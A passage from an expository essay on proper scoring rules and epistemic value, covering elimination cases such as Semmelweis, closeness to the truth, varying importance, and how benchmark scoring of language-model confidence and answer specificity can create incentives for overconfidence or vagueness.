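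Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues allow other weights for safety-critical uses but keep equal weights on thresholds as the default for public benchmarks. They also scored DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-3 with two weightings that favour high thresholds. The scores changed a great deal, and GPT-4o's fell from −5.06 to −13.61 on AIME under the steeper weighting, but the order of the three models stayed the same on every test. When one model is much more overconfident than another, the exact weights may not affect their ranking.

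They matter more when models perform similarly and wrong answers harm some users more than others. Suppose one user has a threshold of 50%, another has a threshold of 90%, and a model has an answer with an 80% chance of being right. The first user would want the answer and the second would want the model to decline. If the model gives the answer and states 80%, each user can decide whether to rely on it. If the model has to decide whether to answer without knowing who is asking, its choice will be wrong for one of them.

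A benchmark that combines both users' results in one score also has to decide how much weight to give each user. Under the original marks, answering instead of declining gains 0.6 for the first user and loses 1.0 for the second, so the model should decline. Under the rescaled marks of Wu, Liu and colleagues, the first user still gains 0.6 but the second loses only 0.2, so the model should answer. Each user's preference is the same under both sets of marks, but the original marks give more weight to the user who fears errors more. A benchmark can avoid the choice by publishing results for several thresholds, but readers then need to know their own threshold.

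## Which epistemic values do accuracy scores leave out?

The rules in the last section weigh errors differently, but each grades a credence only by how close it is to the truth. Many philosophers think other things matter too. Much of their evidence comes from cases where someone's beliefs seem to improve while their accuracy score gets worse.

### Ruling out a false claim

Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, describe a murder with three suspects. Tom is guilty, but a detective gives him a 1/7 probability of guilt and gives Dick and Harry 3/7 each. She then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two. She lowers her credence in Harry's guilt to zero and keeps the other two in the same ratio, which gives 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick.

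She has ruled out a falsehood and seems to have lost nothing, yet her total Brier loss rises from 1.102 to 1.125. Her loss falls by 0.17 on Tom and 0.18 on Harry, but rises by 0.38 on Dick. If she starts out thinking the two innocent suspects are equally likely to be guilty, ruling one of them out raises her total loss whenever she initially considers each more than about 2.7 times as likely to be guilty as the actual culprit.

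The effect lasts longer with more suspects. Suppose there are ten innocent suspects, and the detective starts out thinking each is three times as likely to have done it as the actual culprit. She clears them one by one. Her Brier loss rises from 1.03 to 1.125 as she clears the first nine, then drops to zero when she clears the tenth.

In cases like the detective's, the log and spherical scores have the same problem if we score each claim separately and add up the losses, but not if we apply one formula to the whole list of rival claims. With one formula, the log score depends only on the credence in the true claim, and the spherical score divides that credence by the Euclidean length of the vector of all the credences.

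| Rule | Starting credences (first claim true) | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 | 1.102 | 1.125 |
| Log, one formula | 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| Spherical, one formula | 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Spherical, summed | 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Log, summed | 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 | 3.07 | 2.77 |
| Log, summed | 1/13, 6/13, 6/13 | 3.80 | 3.89 |

The summed form matters because the standard accuracy argument for the laws of probability relies on it. In an early draft of the same paper, Lewis and Fallis (2016) prove that the problem affects every strictly proper rule that adds up separate losses and treats truths and falsehoods symmetrically.

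Strict propriety keeps these rules from rewarding overclaiming, but it also makes them penalize some eliminations of false claims. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in a claim. If she moved to certainty, she would have an even chance of losing nothing and of losing the maximum. Under a strictly proper rule, she must expect this to be worse than staying at 1/2, so the loss at 1/2 has to be less than half the maximum. Now suppose she gives 1/2 to each of two false claims and zero to the true one. If she rules out one falsehood, her credence in the other rises to 1. One loss at the maximum then replaces two that were each less than half of it, so her total loss goes up. Because the losses change smoothly, the same thing happens if the true claim starts with a tiny credence instead of zero.

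### Semmelweis and the doctors

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson argue in *Accuracy-first epistemology and scientific progress* that cases like the detective's are everywhere in the history of science. Their main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who found that childbed fever became much rarer in a maternity ward when doctors washed their hands. He thought that doctors were carrying particles from corpses out of the dissection room. Most of his colleagues blamed bad air and ignored him, and many women died before those colleagues changed their minds.

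Semmelweis was right that the disease travels on hands but wrong about the role of corpses, since microbes carry it. Lewis and colleagues therefore use two claims: H, that the disease travels on hands, and M, that microbes carry it. They imagine a typical doctor of the time who has a credence of 0.2 in H and 0.01 in M, and who treats the two as independent. The evidence about hand washing rules out both combinations in which H is false.

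| Hypothesis | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| On hands, by microbes (true) | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| On hands, not by microbes (includes Semmelweis's theory) | 0.198 | 0.99 |
| Not on hands, by microbes | 0.008 | 0 |
| Not on hands, not by microbes (includes bad air) | 0.792 | 0 |

Lewis and colleagues add up the Brier losses over all sixteen claims that can be built from H and M, and the total rises from 6.648 to 7.840. The loss on H falls from 0.64 to 0. But the loss on the claim that the disease travels on hands and not by microbes rises from 0.04 to 0.98, as does the loss on the claim that it travels on hands if and only if microbes carry it. The doctor had been nearly right about the latter by accident, because he thought both parts of it were false.

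They call the change progress because it removes the dominant false theory and raises the doctor's credence in the true hypothesis. They also say that ignoring the evidence was a tragedy partly because it left European doctors with worse beliefs than they should have had. They expect such cases to be common because scientists usually test the hypotheses they find plausible, and the truth is often not yet one of them. For example, the Michelson–Morley experiment counted against a stationary ether and so favoured an ether dragged along by the Earth, but there is no ether.

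### Were the doctors just unlucky?

Someone who values only accuracy can reply that believing Semmelweis would have been the right policy with an unlucky result. The same reply applies to the detective. She thought Dick three times as likely as Tom to be the murderer, and if Dick had done it, clearing Harry would have cut her Brier loss from 0.53 to 0.125. Under a strictly proper rule, standard Bayesian updating minimises expected loss but doesn't guarantee that the actual loss will fall.

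Lewis and colleagues answer that this damages the idea of epistemic value too much, because it implies that a doctor who believed Semmelweis would have been epistemically worse off until further research helped. Lewis and Fallis also deny that the evidence was unlucky in the usual way. Five heads in a row from a fair coin are misleading because they favour the false hypothesis that the coin is biased. By contrast, the evidence that clears Harry could not have turned up if he were guilty, and it does not favour Dick over Tom.

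The change in credences does not favour Dick if we compare ratios, since both credences rise by a factor of 1.75. But Dick gains 0.32 and Tom only 0.11, so it does favour Dick if we compare differences. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, shows that the Brier score never gets worse when the true claim gains at least as much credence, measured as a difference, as every false one. He thinks Lewis and Fallis need a reason to prefer ratios.

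Park supports this with an example. A card is drawn from a shuffled deck, and you hold a ticket in a lottery that will go ahead only if the card is a heart. If it does go ahead, your ticket has a 1% chance of winning. The card is in fact a heart and your ticket wins, but you learn only that the card isn't black. Your credence in the truth doubles from 0.25% to 0.5%, but your credence in "a heart and a losing ticket" also doubles, from 24.75% to 49.5%, and your Brier loss rises from 1.37 to 1.49. If the ticket had an even chance of winning, the same news would lower your loss from 1.09 to 0.88. Park thinks a good measure should be sensitive to how specific the truth is, and a measure that looks only at ratios is not.

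The example shows that the intuition about eliminations is less secure than it first seems. The two sides disagree about whether being fairly sure of one falsehood is worse than being torn between two. Anyone who thinks it can be worse has a reason to accept some of the Brier score's verdicts, though not necessarily its verdict on Semmelweis.

A different reply accepts that the doctors would have made scientific progress but denies that this has to be an epistemic improvement. Believing Semmelweis would have saved lives, which could explain why we think it better. Lewis and colleagues agree that this is plausible for Semmelweis, but answer with Foucault's 1850 experiment, which compared the speed of light in air and water and had no immediate practical use. Scientists took it to refute Newton's theory that light is made of particles, and this still looks like progress, even though the wave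 theory it supported was not true either.

### Closeness to the truth

Semmelweis's theory was false, but it correctly identified doctors' hands as a source of childbed fever, whereas the theory of bad air got nothing right. So perhaps the doctors would have gained by moving from one false hypothesis to another that was closer to the truth. Philosophers call this closeness verisimilitude or truthlikeness. Karl Popper wanted to use it to explain how science can advance through a series of false theories. He proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies more truths without implying more falsehoods, or fewer falsehoods without losing any truths. The definition failed because adding a truth to a false theory also adds new falsehoods.

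In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie measures a forecast's distance from the truth by counting its errors. If tomorrow will be hot and rainy, the forecast "hot and dry" is one error away and "cold and dry" is two. A score that treats every claim equally gives both forecasts the same result, because each gets three claims right. "Hot and dry" is right that it will be hot, that it will be hot or rainy, and that it will be hot or dry. "Cold and dry" is right that it will be hot or dry, that it will be cold or rainy, and that it will be hot if and only if it is rainy.

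Oddie argues that no proper rule can reward closeness to the truth, even if it gives some claims more weight than others. He relies on a principle he calls Proximity. Under this principle, if someone spreads her credence over several false hypotheses and then moves all of it to the one closest to the truth, she cannot become less accurate.

Strictly proper rules violate Proximity. Suppose the weather will be hot and rainy, and a forecaster is split evenly between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", each of which contains one error. Her credence is 1/2 that it will be hot and 1/2 that it will rain, so her Brier loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she becomes certain that it will be hot and dry, she loses nothing on the heat and 1 on the rain. Her loss has doubled, although Proximity implies that she is no worse off. As in the proof about eliminations, the cause is that the loss at 1/2 has to be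 less than half the maximum. Oddie finds Proximity compelling and concludes that strictly proper rules do not measure accuracy.

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, rejects Proximity instead. He says that a forecaster who becomes certain of one false forecast overcommits, which makes her less accurate even if the forecast is as close to the truth as a false one can be. Schoenfield (2022) makes a similar point in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*. Suppose there are three planets, and one person is certain that there are four while another is evenly split between two and four. Both put all their credence one planet away from the truth. Under Proximity, the second person cannot be more accurate, but we can value closeness and still think that spreading credence evenly among falsehoods improves accuracy.

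Schoenfield offers a weaker principle. Suppose two people have the same credences, except that two are swapped. The first person gives the larger of these two to a hypothesis with one error, and the second gives it to a hypothesis with that error and another. The first person should then count as more accurate. A version of the Brier score satisfies this principle. Suppose that in the weather example both forecasters give 0.3 to the truth, "hot and rainy", and 0.1 to "cold and rainy". The first gives 0.5 to "hot and dry" and 0.1 to "cold and dry", and the second does the reverse. If we score only their credences in heat and in rain, the first forecaster's Brier penalty is 0.40 and the second's is 0.72.

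Dunn and Schoenfield seem to have the stronger argument. Proximity implies that someone loses nothing by becoming certain of a falsehood she had thought only 50% likely, which is hard to accept for any measure of accuracy. Mărginean's *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (2026) also defends combining closeness and accuracy against Oddie.

Schoenfield also explains why adding closeness as a separate reward would be awkward. Suppose someone's evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is one. If closeness earned its own points, she might reason that she should move her 0.1 from one planet to seven, which her evidence has ruled out, because there are probably eight planets and seven is closer to eight than one is.

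### Weighting some claims more than others

Dunn builds closeness into accuracy by multiplying the loss on each claim by a weight before adding the losses up. In the weather example, "it will be hot" and "it will rain" would get large weights, and "it will be hot if and only if it rains" a small one. The weights depend on the interests of the person being scored, or of whoever is scoring her. The total remains strictly proper as long as every claim has some weight.

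Dunn also uses the weights to argue that ruling out a falsehood can be bad for someone in a way that has nothing to do with Dick and Harry. His example uses three unnamed true claims, which we can take to be that tomorrow will be hot, that it will be rainy and that it will be windy. A forecaster gives 80% to "cold, rainy and windy", 19% to "hot, dry and still", and the last 1% to the other hot forecasts, including the true one. She then learns that it will be hot. Her credence in heat rises from 0.2 to 1, but her credences in rain and in wind each fall from 0.81 to 0.03, because nearly all her credence moves to "hot, dry and still". Her Brier loss on the three claims rises from 0.71 to 1.87. Dunn calls this "a bad trade", which is hard to dispute, and Lewis and Fallis don't dispute it. They say only that their principle concerns accuracy, and that closeness to the truth can outweigh it.

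Weighting the claims reverses the result for Semmelweis. Lewis and colleagues give full weight to H, M and their negations and none to the other claims. With these weights, the loss falls from 3.240 to 1.960. (Their text gives the first figure as 3.266, but the entries in their table add up to 3.240.) The loss also falls under less extreme weights, as long as each of the other claims counts for less than about half as much as each of these four. Giving these four more weight fits what made the case a tragedy, because whether doctors should wash their hands depends on H, not on whether H and M have the same truth value.

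The same method does not help with Foucault's result. Lewis and colleagues describe light with two claims, that it comes in discrete units and that it obeys a wave equation. Both are true, but Newton accepted only the first and Huygens only the second. Their imagined physicist gives 40% to Newton's theory, 40% to Huygens's, 0.4% to both claims being true and 19.6% to neither being true. When Foucault's result rules out Newton's theory, most of its 40% goes to Huygens's theory, which is just as far from the truth. The loss on the two claims and their negations rises from 1.420 to 2.188.

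A veritist can reasonably say that this loss is real, since the physicist's credence that light comes in discrete units drops from 40% to under 1%, and light does come in discrete units. The experiment could still have been progress, because eliminating a false theory helped later physicists find the true one, just as the detective's first nine eliminations helped with the tenth. Lewis and colleagues find this idea of deferred progress highly counterintuitive, and a reader's verdict on the case probably depends on whether they agree.

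Weights also make it less clear what the score measures. Lewis and Fallis imagine a Brier score that gives a weight of 1 to the claim that squirrels eat nuts and one millionth to every other claim. It is strictly proper, but nobody would call it a measure of how accurate someone's beliefs are. Dunn's weights are far more sensible, but they also come from what people care about. If caring more about some truths than others counts as a second value, he can't keep accuracy as the only one.

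### Other things a belief can have going for it

Informativeness is how many possibilities a claim rules out. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that inquirers want truth but also information, and can reasonably risk error to get more information. For the first section's question about √867, whose correct answer is 85, a model that answered "some number below 200" with 100% confidence would be right and have a Brier loss of zero. That is better than the loss of 0.04 for answering 85 with 80% confidence, though 85 is plainly the better answer. Popper similarly held that the more specific of two truths is closer to the whole truth. Oddie points out that the same can't hold for falsehoods, because a false claim doesn't get better just by being more specific.

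Catherine Elgin has argued that understanding can depend on claims that are not true. A standard example is the ideal gas, a model in which molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, and a physicist should have close to zero credence that one is. But the model helps us see why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. Lewis and colleagues also consider explanation as one possible account of scientific progress. It fits the case of a doctor who comes to believe that childbed fever travels on hands and can then explain the deaths in the ward. It fits Foucault's case less well, because his result leaves the physicist only 67% confident that light obeys a wave equation, which is hardly enough to know it or to base an explanation on it.

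Evidentialists such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman put fit with the evidence first among epistemic values. Suppose two people are waiting for the toss of a fair coin. One has a credence of 0.5 in heads, and the other has 0.99 because of a hunch. If the coin lands heads, the first person has a Brier loss of 0.25 and the second has 0.0001. The second person is more accurate, but most of us would say that the first had the better belief.

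Coherence is the last candidate. Ramsey treated the laws of probability as laws of consistency, which extend logic to partial beliefs. On that view, someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't is mistaken whether or not it rains, like someone who believes a contradiction.

### Can accuracy explain the other values?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Alvin Goldman, explains that a veritist has to show either that these things are not virtues or that they are good only because of their connection with accuracy.

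To explain why coherence matters, a veritist can use the earlier argument that incoherent credences always have a more accurate alternative. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has a Brier loss of 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have lower losses in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72. According to the encyclopedia, this defence of veritism is not circular, because an opponent can agree that coherence follows if accuracy is the only value without agreeing that accuracy is the only value.

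The veritist accounts for fit with the evidence through separate accuracy arguments for matching one's credence to a known chance, for updating in the Bayesian way, and for spreading credence evenly when there is no evidence. She says these principles together cover most of what we mean by following the evidence. The person with the hunch about the coin got lucky, but someone who knows that the coin is fair expects a lower loss from a credence of 0.5 than from one of 0.99.

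Christopher Meacham raised two objections to this in 2018. The arguments use different rules for choosing between credences, and those rules might not be compatible. Some of the rules may also depend on something besides truth. For example, Pettigrew's argument for even credences uses the rule of minimising the worst possible loss, while the argument for Bayesian updating uses the rule of minimising the expected loss. If someone knows that an event has a 0.9 chance, minimising the expected loss leads to a credence of 0.9, with a worst possible Brier loss of 0.81. Minimising the worst possible loss leads to a credence of 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 whatever happens.

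The veritist can say that the first rule applies only before any evidence comes in and the second only afterwards, but accuracy alone does not determine when to switch. Wanting to avoid the worst case also looks like an attitude to risk, which is the sort of thing Meacham's second objection is about.

She has easier replies about informativeness and understanding. Someone who is 80% sure that the answer is 85 also has fairly accurate credences about whether it is odd or above 50, unlike someone who knows only that it is below 200. So if we score credences in many claims, the more informative belief tends to score better on accuracy alone. The ideal gas model may be useful because it conveys the truth that the size of the molecules and the forces between them make little difference to the pressure of an ordinary gas. It is less clear that accuracy can account for everything we value in an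 explanation.

### One claim or many

Dunn distinguishes local rules, which score one credence in one claim, from global rules, which score a whole set of credences. A benchmark that collects one answer and one confidence per question uses a local rule and then averages the scores. Several of the values in this section don't apply in that setting.

Elimination cases, in which a model learns that one of the false answers is false, are the clearest example. Suppose Tom is the murderer, and a model that has answered "Tom" learns that Harry is innocent. Its confidence in its answer should rise from 1/7 to 1/4, which lowers its Brier loss from 0.73 to 0.56. If it had answered "Dick", its confidence should rise from 3/7 to 3/4, which raises its loss from 0.18 to 0.56. Any rule that rewards moving towards the truth would also raise the loss in this second case. Neither score includes the model's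 credence that Harry is guilty, which is where the improvement happened. Elimination cases are therefore a serious problem for the Brier score as a measure of a whole state of belief, but they give no reason to avoid it for grading a single stated confidence.

| Value | Applies to a single graded claim? | What a score would have to take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Yes | How much the answer rules out |
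| Closeness to the truth | Yes, if wrong answers can be more or less wrong | How far the answer is from the right one |
| Fit with the evidence | Yes | What the evidence supported, as well as the outcome |
| Ruling out false rivals | No | Credences in the rival answers |
| Even spread among falsehoods | No | Credences in at least two false claims |
| Coherence | No | Credences in related claims |
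| Understanding | Rarely | How the claims explain one another |

Measuring calibration also takes many answers, though they can be to unrelated questions. Each credence has its own fit with the evidence, but a single outcome rarely reveals it. For example, the hunch about the coin looks excellent after one toss, even though a hundred tosses would make it look terrible.

Grading answers only as right or wrong leaves out how close they are to the truth. Answers of 84 and 107 both count as 0, although 84 would be good enough for many purposes. Informativeness is the harder problem for a language model, because the veritist's reply no longer works. It depended on scoring many claims at once, and here the model is scored on one claim that it chooses itself. Unless the question fixes how specific the answer must be, a model can lower its loss by giving a less specific one.

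## What happens to a proper rule when another value is added?

A developer may want a score to reflect importance, informativeness or decisiveness as well as accuracy. Whether honest reporting still gets the best expected score depends on where the extra value enters the formula. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, the expected Brier loss for stating a confidence of q is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is lowest at q = 0.7.

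An addition that does not depend on q can't move this minimum. If the developer takes 1 off the loss for every right answer, the expected loss falls by 0.7 whatever the model states. A weight that she fixes before she knows the outcome doesn't move the minimum either. If a question about drug doses counts three times as much as one about films, the expected loss on the drug question is 0.63 + 3(q − 0.7)², which is still lowest at q = 0.7. She can also mix proper rules, such as half the Brier score plus half the log score. The expected loss is still lowest at 0.7 because that is where each score's expected loss is lowest.

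A bonus for the stated confidence itself changes which confidence has the best expected score, and so does weighting the score differently for right and wrong answers.

| Change to the Brier score, p = 0.7 | Expected loss at q = 0.7 | Best report | Expected loss at the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 1 off the loss for a right answer | −0.490 | 0.70 | −0.490 |
| Triple weight for an important question | 0.630 | 0.70 | 0.630 |
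| Half Brier, half log | 0.410 | 0.70 | 0.410 |
| Bonus of 0.2(q − ½)² | 0.202 | 0.75 | 0.200 |
| Double loss for wrong answers | 0.357 | 0.54 | 0.323 |

### A bonus for the stated confidence

Suppose the developer finds answers at 50% unhelpful and subtracts a bonus b(q) from the Brier loss to encourage decisive reports. The slope of the expected loss is then 2(q − p) − b′(q). For the honest report q = p to minimize the expected loss, this slope must be zero there, so b′(p) must be zero. This must hold for every p, so the bonus must be a constant. The same holds for any smooth proper rule, because its expected loss already has a slope of zero at the honest report and the bonus adds −b′(p).

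With a bonus of 0.2(q − ½)², the slope of the expected loss at p = 0.7 is 2(q − 0.7) − 0.4(q − 0.5), which is zero at q = 0.75, so the best report is 0.75 instead of 0.7. In general, the best report is 25% further from one half than p is, so a model with a 90% chance of being right does best by reporting 100%. A penalty of the same size, meant to encourage caution, would move the best report from 0.7 to 0.67.

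The absolute score is an extreme case. Subtracting a decisiveness bonus of (q − ½)² from the Brier score leaves |q − y| − ¼, which is the absolute score shifted by a constant. So the absolute score rewards claims of certainty because it is equivalent to the Brier score with too large a bonus for decisiveness.

The developer doesn't need the bonus, which only adds a reward for becoming more confident without good reason. The Brier score already rewards a model for finding out more and becoming more confident as a result, because an honest report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09, against 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7.

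### Weights that depend on the outcome

If errors on false claims count double, a model that gives a claim probability 0.7 and reports confidence q has an expected loss of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.6q². This is lowest at q = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Doubling the weight changes the best report as much as doubling the odds that the claim is false, so odds of 7 to 3 in favour become 7 to 6. For any probability p, the best report is p/(2 − p) under every strictly proper rule with these weights.

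*A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance* (Janda, 2023) illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. If we add up her Brier losses over all the wakings, tails counts twice, so the credence in heads that minimizes her expected total loss is 1/3 rather than 1/2.

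Benchmarks can introduce such weights by accident. Suppose a developer averages the losses on right answers and on wrong answers separately, then averages the two results so that both groups count equally. For a model that is right 70% of the time and can't tell which answers are right, the best report is now 50% instead of 70%.

The rule with weight 6t also penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but it stays proper because its losses on right answers change to match.

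### When a claim's importance depends on the facts

In *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, Levinstein (2018) argues that importance creates a problem of this kind for veritists. He imagines Bob, who writes a Wikipedia article on the history of his front lawn. The editors reject it because even well-verified facts about the lawn are not worth knowing. Fixed weights on claims, like Dunn's, can account for this case.

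But how much a claim matters often depends on what else is true. Robert Caro has written thousands of pages on the life of Lyndon Johnson, who transformed the US Senate and became president. Johnson nearly lost his second Senate race. A loss would have ended his career, and the details of his boyhood would have mattered much less. So the weight on a claim about his boyhood should be high if he became president and low if he didn't.

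Suppose the weight is 2 if Johnson became president and 1 if he did not. Two people who don't know how his career went both have a credence of 0.7 in the boyhood claim. One thinks the claim has no bearing on whether he became president, so her best report is 0.7. The other thinks he had an 80% chance of becoming president if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. For her, the average weight is 1.8 if the claim is true and 1.2 if it is false, so her best report is 0.78. A proper rule would make 0.7 the best report for both.

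Levinstein proves that an additive, truth-directed and differentiable rule isn't proper if a claim's weight can differ between two possible situations in which the claim has the same truth value. Reshaping the loss instead of weighting it doesn't help. Suppose the claim is true in situations A and C and false in B. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in it might have narrowed the possibilities to A and B, or to B and C. For 0.7 to be the best report in both cases, the loss must change with the report at the same rate in A as in C. If this holds for every credence, the losses in A and C can differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the best report.

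Levinstein considers two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to deny that importance varies between worlds, but particle physics seems worth knowing because the particles exist. The second is to give up additivity. He says it is unknown whether any non-additive rule would solve the problem, and he doubts that giving up additivity is well motivated. Someone's certainty that Johnson was born in Texas seems to count for more in a world where Johnson became president, whatever else she believes.

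Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, suggest requiring something weaker than propriety instead. They argue that the usual case for immodesty rules out only conflicts between a person's credences and her own epistemic values. On that view, the first person can keep the varying weights because she still expects 0.7 to score best, while the second has to change her values or her credences. This may be enough for judging one person by her own standards, but it doesn't help a benchmark, which has to apply one rule to models with many different credences.

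### A weighted rule that stays proper

Janda's reply to Levinstein lets importance vary while keeping additivity, truth-directedness, differentiability and propriety. He shifts each credence before scoring it, as the developer did with reports before applying the cubic rule, so that the honest credence becomes the report with the best expected score under the weights.

When false claims count double and the probability is 0.7, a credence of 0.54 has the lowest expected loss under the weighted Brier score. Janda's rule therefore scores a credence of 0.7 as if it were 0.54. It leaves 0 and 1 in place and stretches the rest of the scale to fit, so it scores 0.6 as 0.46 and 0.8 as 0.69. The expected losses are then 0.331 for a credence of 0.6, 0.323 for 0.7 and 0.354 for 0.8, so the honest credence does best.

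Janda's result is consistent with Levinstein's theorem, which shows that applying varying weights to a strictly proper rule makes it improper. Janda instead applies the weights to an improper rule whose distortion cancels the one the weights introduce.

The drawback is that to shift a credence by the right amount, the scorer has to know the probability that the claim is true and how its truth correlates with whatever makes it important. Janda calls this "a demanding assumption" and says he doesn't know how to avoid it. If the probability is an objective chance, a scorer who knows it could measure the distance from q to p directly, without waiting for the outcome.

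If it is the person's own probability, as Janda says philosophers often assume, the score for one credence depends on her other beliefs. The two people with a credence of 0.7 in the boyhood claim would get different scores for that credence in the same world. The total is still formally a sum, but Levinstein wanted additivity because it makes the value of each credence independent of the rest. Here the values are not independent, so his objection still applies in substance.

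Nobody observes p in a benchmark, so the weights must not need correcting. But weights can depend on the outcome even if the developer sets them before the model answers. Suppose she gives double weight to medical questions whose correct answer is "this is an emergency". A model that answers "not an emergency" with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by stating 54%, because the question counts double only if that answer is wrong. If it answers "emergency" with the same chance of being right, it does best by stating 82%. She can avoid this by setting the weights from the questions alone.

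### Why vague answers score well

Informativeness raises a different problem, because a model can lower its expected Brier loss, p(1 − p), by making a vaguer claim while still reporting its confidence honestly. Suppose a question asks where a painter was born and the grader accepts any true answer. "In Ghent" at 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, while "in Europe" at 99% has an expected loss of 0.01. The log score also favours the vaguer answer, with an expected loss of 0.06 compared with 0.61. All strictly proper rules favour claims that are close to certain, so switching to another one will not solve the problem.

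The developer can correct this with a separate reward for content, given only if the answer is right. One way to measure content is by how far an answer narrows the possibilities. Suppose the painter could have been born in any of 1,000 cities, of which 400 are in Europe and 10 in Belgium. We can divide 1,000 by the number of cities the answer leaves, take the logarithm, and divide that by the logarithm of 1,000, so that naming the city scores 1. The last column below is the expected content reward minus the expected Brier loss.

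| Answer | Probability of being right | Expected Brier loss | Content | Expected combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Ghent | 70% | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| In Belgium | 90% | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| In Europe | 99% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

"In Belgium" scores slightly higher than the most specific answer, "in Ghent". If content counted double, "in Ghent" would win by 1.19 to 1.11. In either case, the best confidence to state for "in Ghent" is 70%, because the content reward does not depend on the stated confidence q.

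If the developer rewarded content whether or not the answer was right, a model could name a city at random, state 0.1% confidence and collect nearly the full reward. If she multiplied the reward by the stated confidence, q, the model would gain by overstating its confidence. Even a reward of 0.2q for a right answer would move the best report from 0.70 to 0.77. In training, the reward for a right answer must also be large enough that a model never gains by giving an answer it knows is wrong.

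### Credences over different sets of claims

Philosophers face the same problem with whole states of belief. Strict propriety compares a person's credences only with other credences in the same claims. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, asks what happens if they can also be compared with credences in other claims.

Suppose someone's credences about where a painter was born are 0.7 for Ghent, 0.2 for the rest of Belgium, 0.09 for the rest of Europe and 0.01 for the rest of the world. Her expected Brier loss, summed over these four claims, is 0.46. If she considered only whether the painter was born in Europe, it would be 0.02, summed over the two possibilities. If her only credence were 1 in "the painter was born somewhere", it would be zero. Averaging over the number of claims doesn't remove the problem, because the expected loss still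 falls as the claims become less specific, from 0.12 to 0.01 to 0.

Pérez Carballo proves that no reasonable measure of epistemic value lets every coherent person expect their own degrees of belief to score better than all alternatives, whatever claims those alternatives cover. The proof does not assume that accuracy is the only value, so the result would still hold if the measure included informativeness.

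Pérez Carballo (2022), in *Downwards Propriety in Epistemic Utility Theory*, considers a weaker requirement, that nobody should expect to gain by merging possibilities she already distinguishes. The Brier score can satisfy it if each claim receives a constant bonus of at least ½, because merging two possibilities with credences a and b removes one bonus and lowers the expected Brier loss by 2ab, which is at most ½. With a bonus of ½, the four credences about the painter have an expected value of 1.54, compared with 0.98 for the two credences about Europe and 0.5 for the single certainty.

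For a fixed set of claims, this bonus is a constant and changes nothing. It matters only when comparing credences over different sets of claims, where it can decide which scores higher. Someone who values accuracy alone therefore has to explain where the bonus comes from. With a bonus of ½, a credence in a truth has positive value if it is above 0.293, and Pérez Carballo finds it implausible that anything about epistemic value singles out that number. The simpler principle that any credence in a truth is at least as good as none would make someone who is almost certain that burning releases phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, better off than someone who has never thought about phlogiston.

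He seems right that the bonus expresses a further value, which is having opinions on more questions. A developer can accept that value, but she should be careful about rewarding it with a bonus for each claim. A model with honest confidence would expect to gain at least a quarter of a point from every claim it added, even one about a coin toss, so the bonus would reward it for padding long answers. Averaging the score across claims without a bonus would instead reward it for being vague.

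### Confidence in long and vague answers

Several recent methods have a model make a less specific claim when it is unsure. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims this way and reports a trade-off between factuality and specificity on two sets of short questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the idea to long texts such as biographies. The model splits its text into separate claims and states a confidence for each. If a claim's confidence is below a threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one whose confidence meets the threshold.

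Goren and colleagues measure the share of claims that Wikipedia does not support and, separately, how much of the original information remains. They estimate the information in a claim such as "born in London" from how many people it fits. Raising the threshold lowers both figures, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. Across five models and two benchmarks, replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones reduced the area under this curve by up to 36% compared with deleting them. A smaller area means fewer errors for the information kept.

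*Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set the level of confidence instead. The model must give as much detail as it can while making only claims that meet that level. In the painter example, a user who asks for 60% gets "in Ghent", one who asks for 85% gets "in Belgium", and one who asks for 95% gets "in Europe". The method relies on accurate confidences, since a model that wrongly puts "in Ghent" at 97% would give that answer to all three users.

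Confidences can be compared without content affecting the result. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a confidence to each sentence of a long answer. It doesn't penalize a false sentence as an error, but the model should give that sentence low confidence. When a model writes its own sentences, what it chooses to write affects its confidence score. *LoVeC* therefore also uses a setting in which models only supply confidences for text they are given, so none of them can gain by being vague.

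### One combined score or several?

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked models for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people. They report both answer accuracy and a combined score. In the combined score, a right answer earns between 0 and 1 depending on how much it narrows down the possibilities, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1. For dates, the right day earns 1, the right year 0.54 and the right century 0.18.

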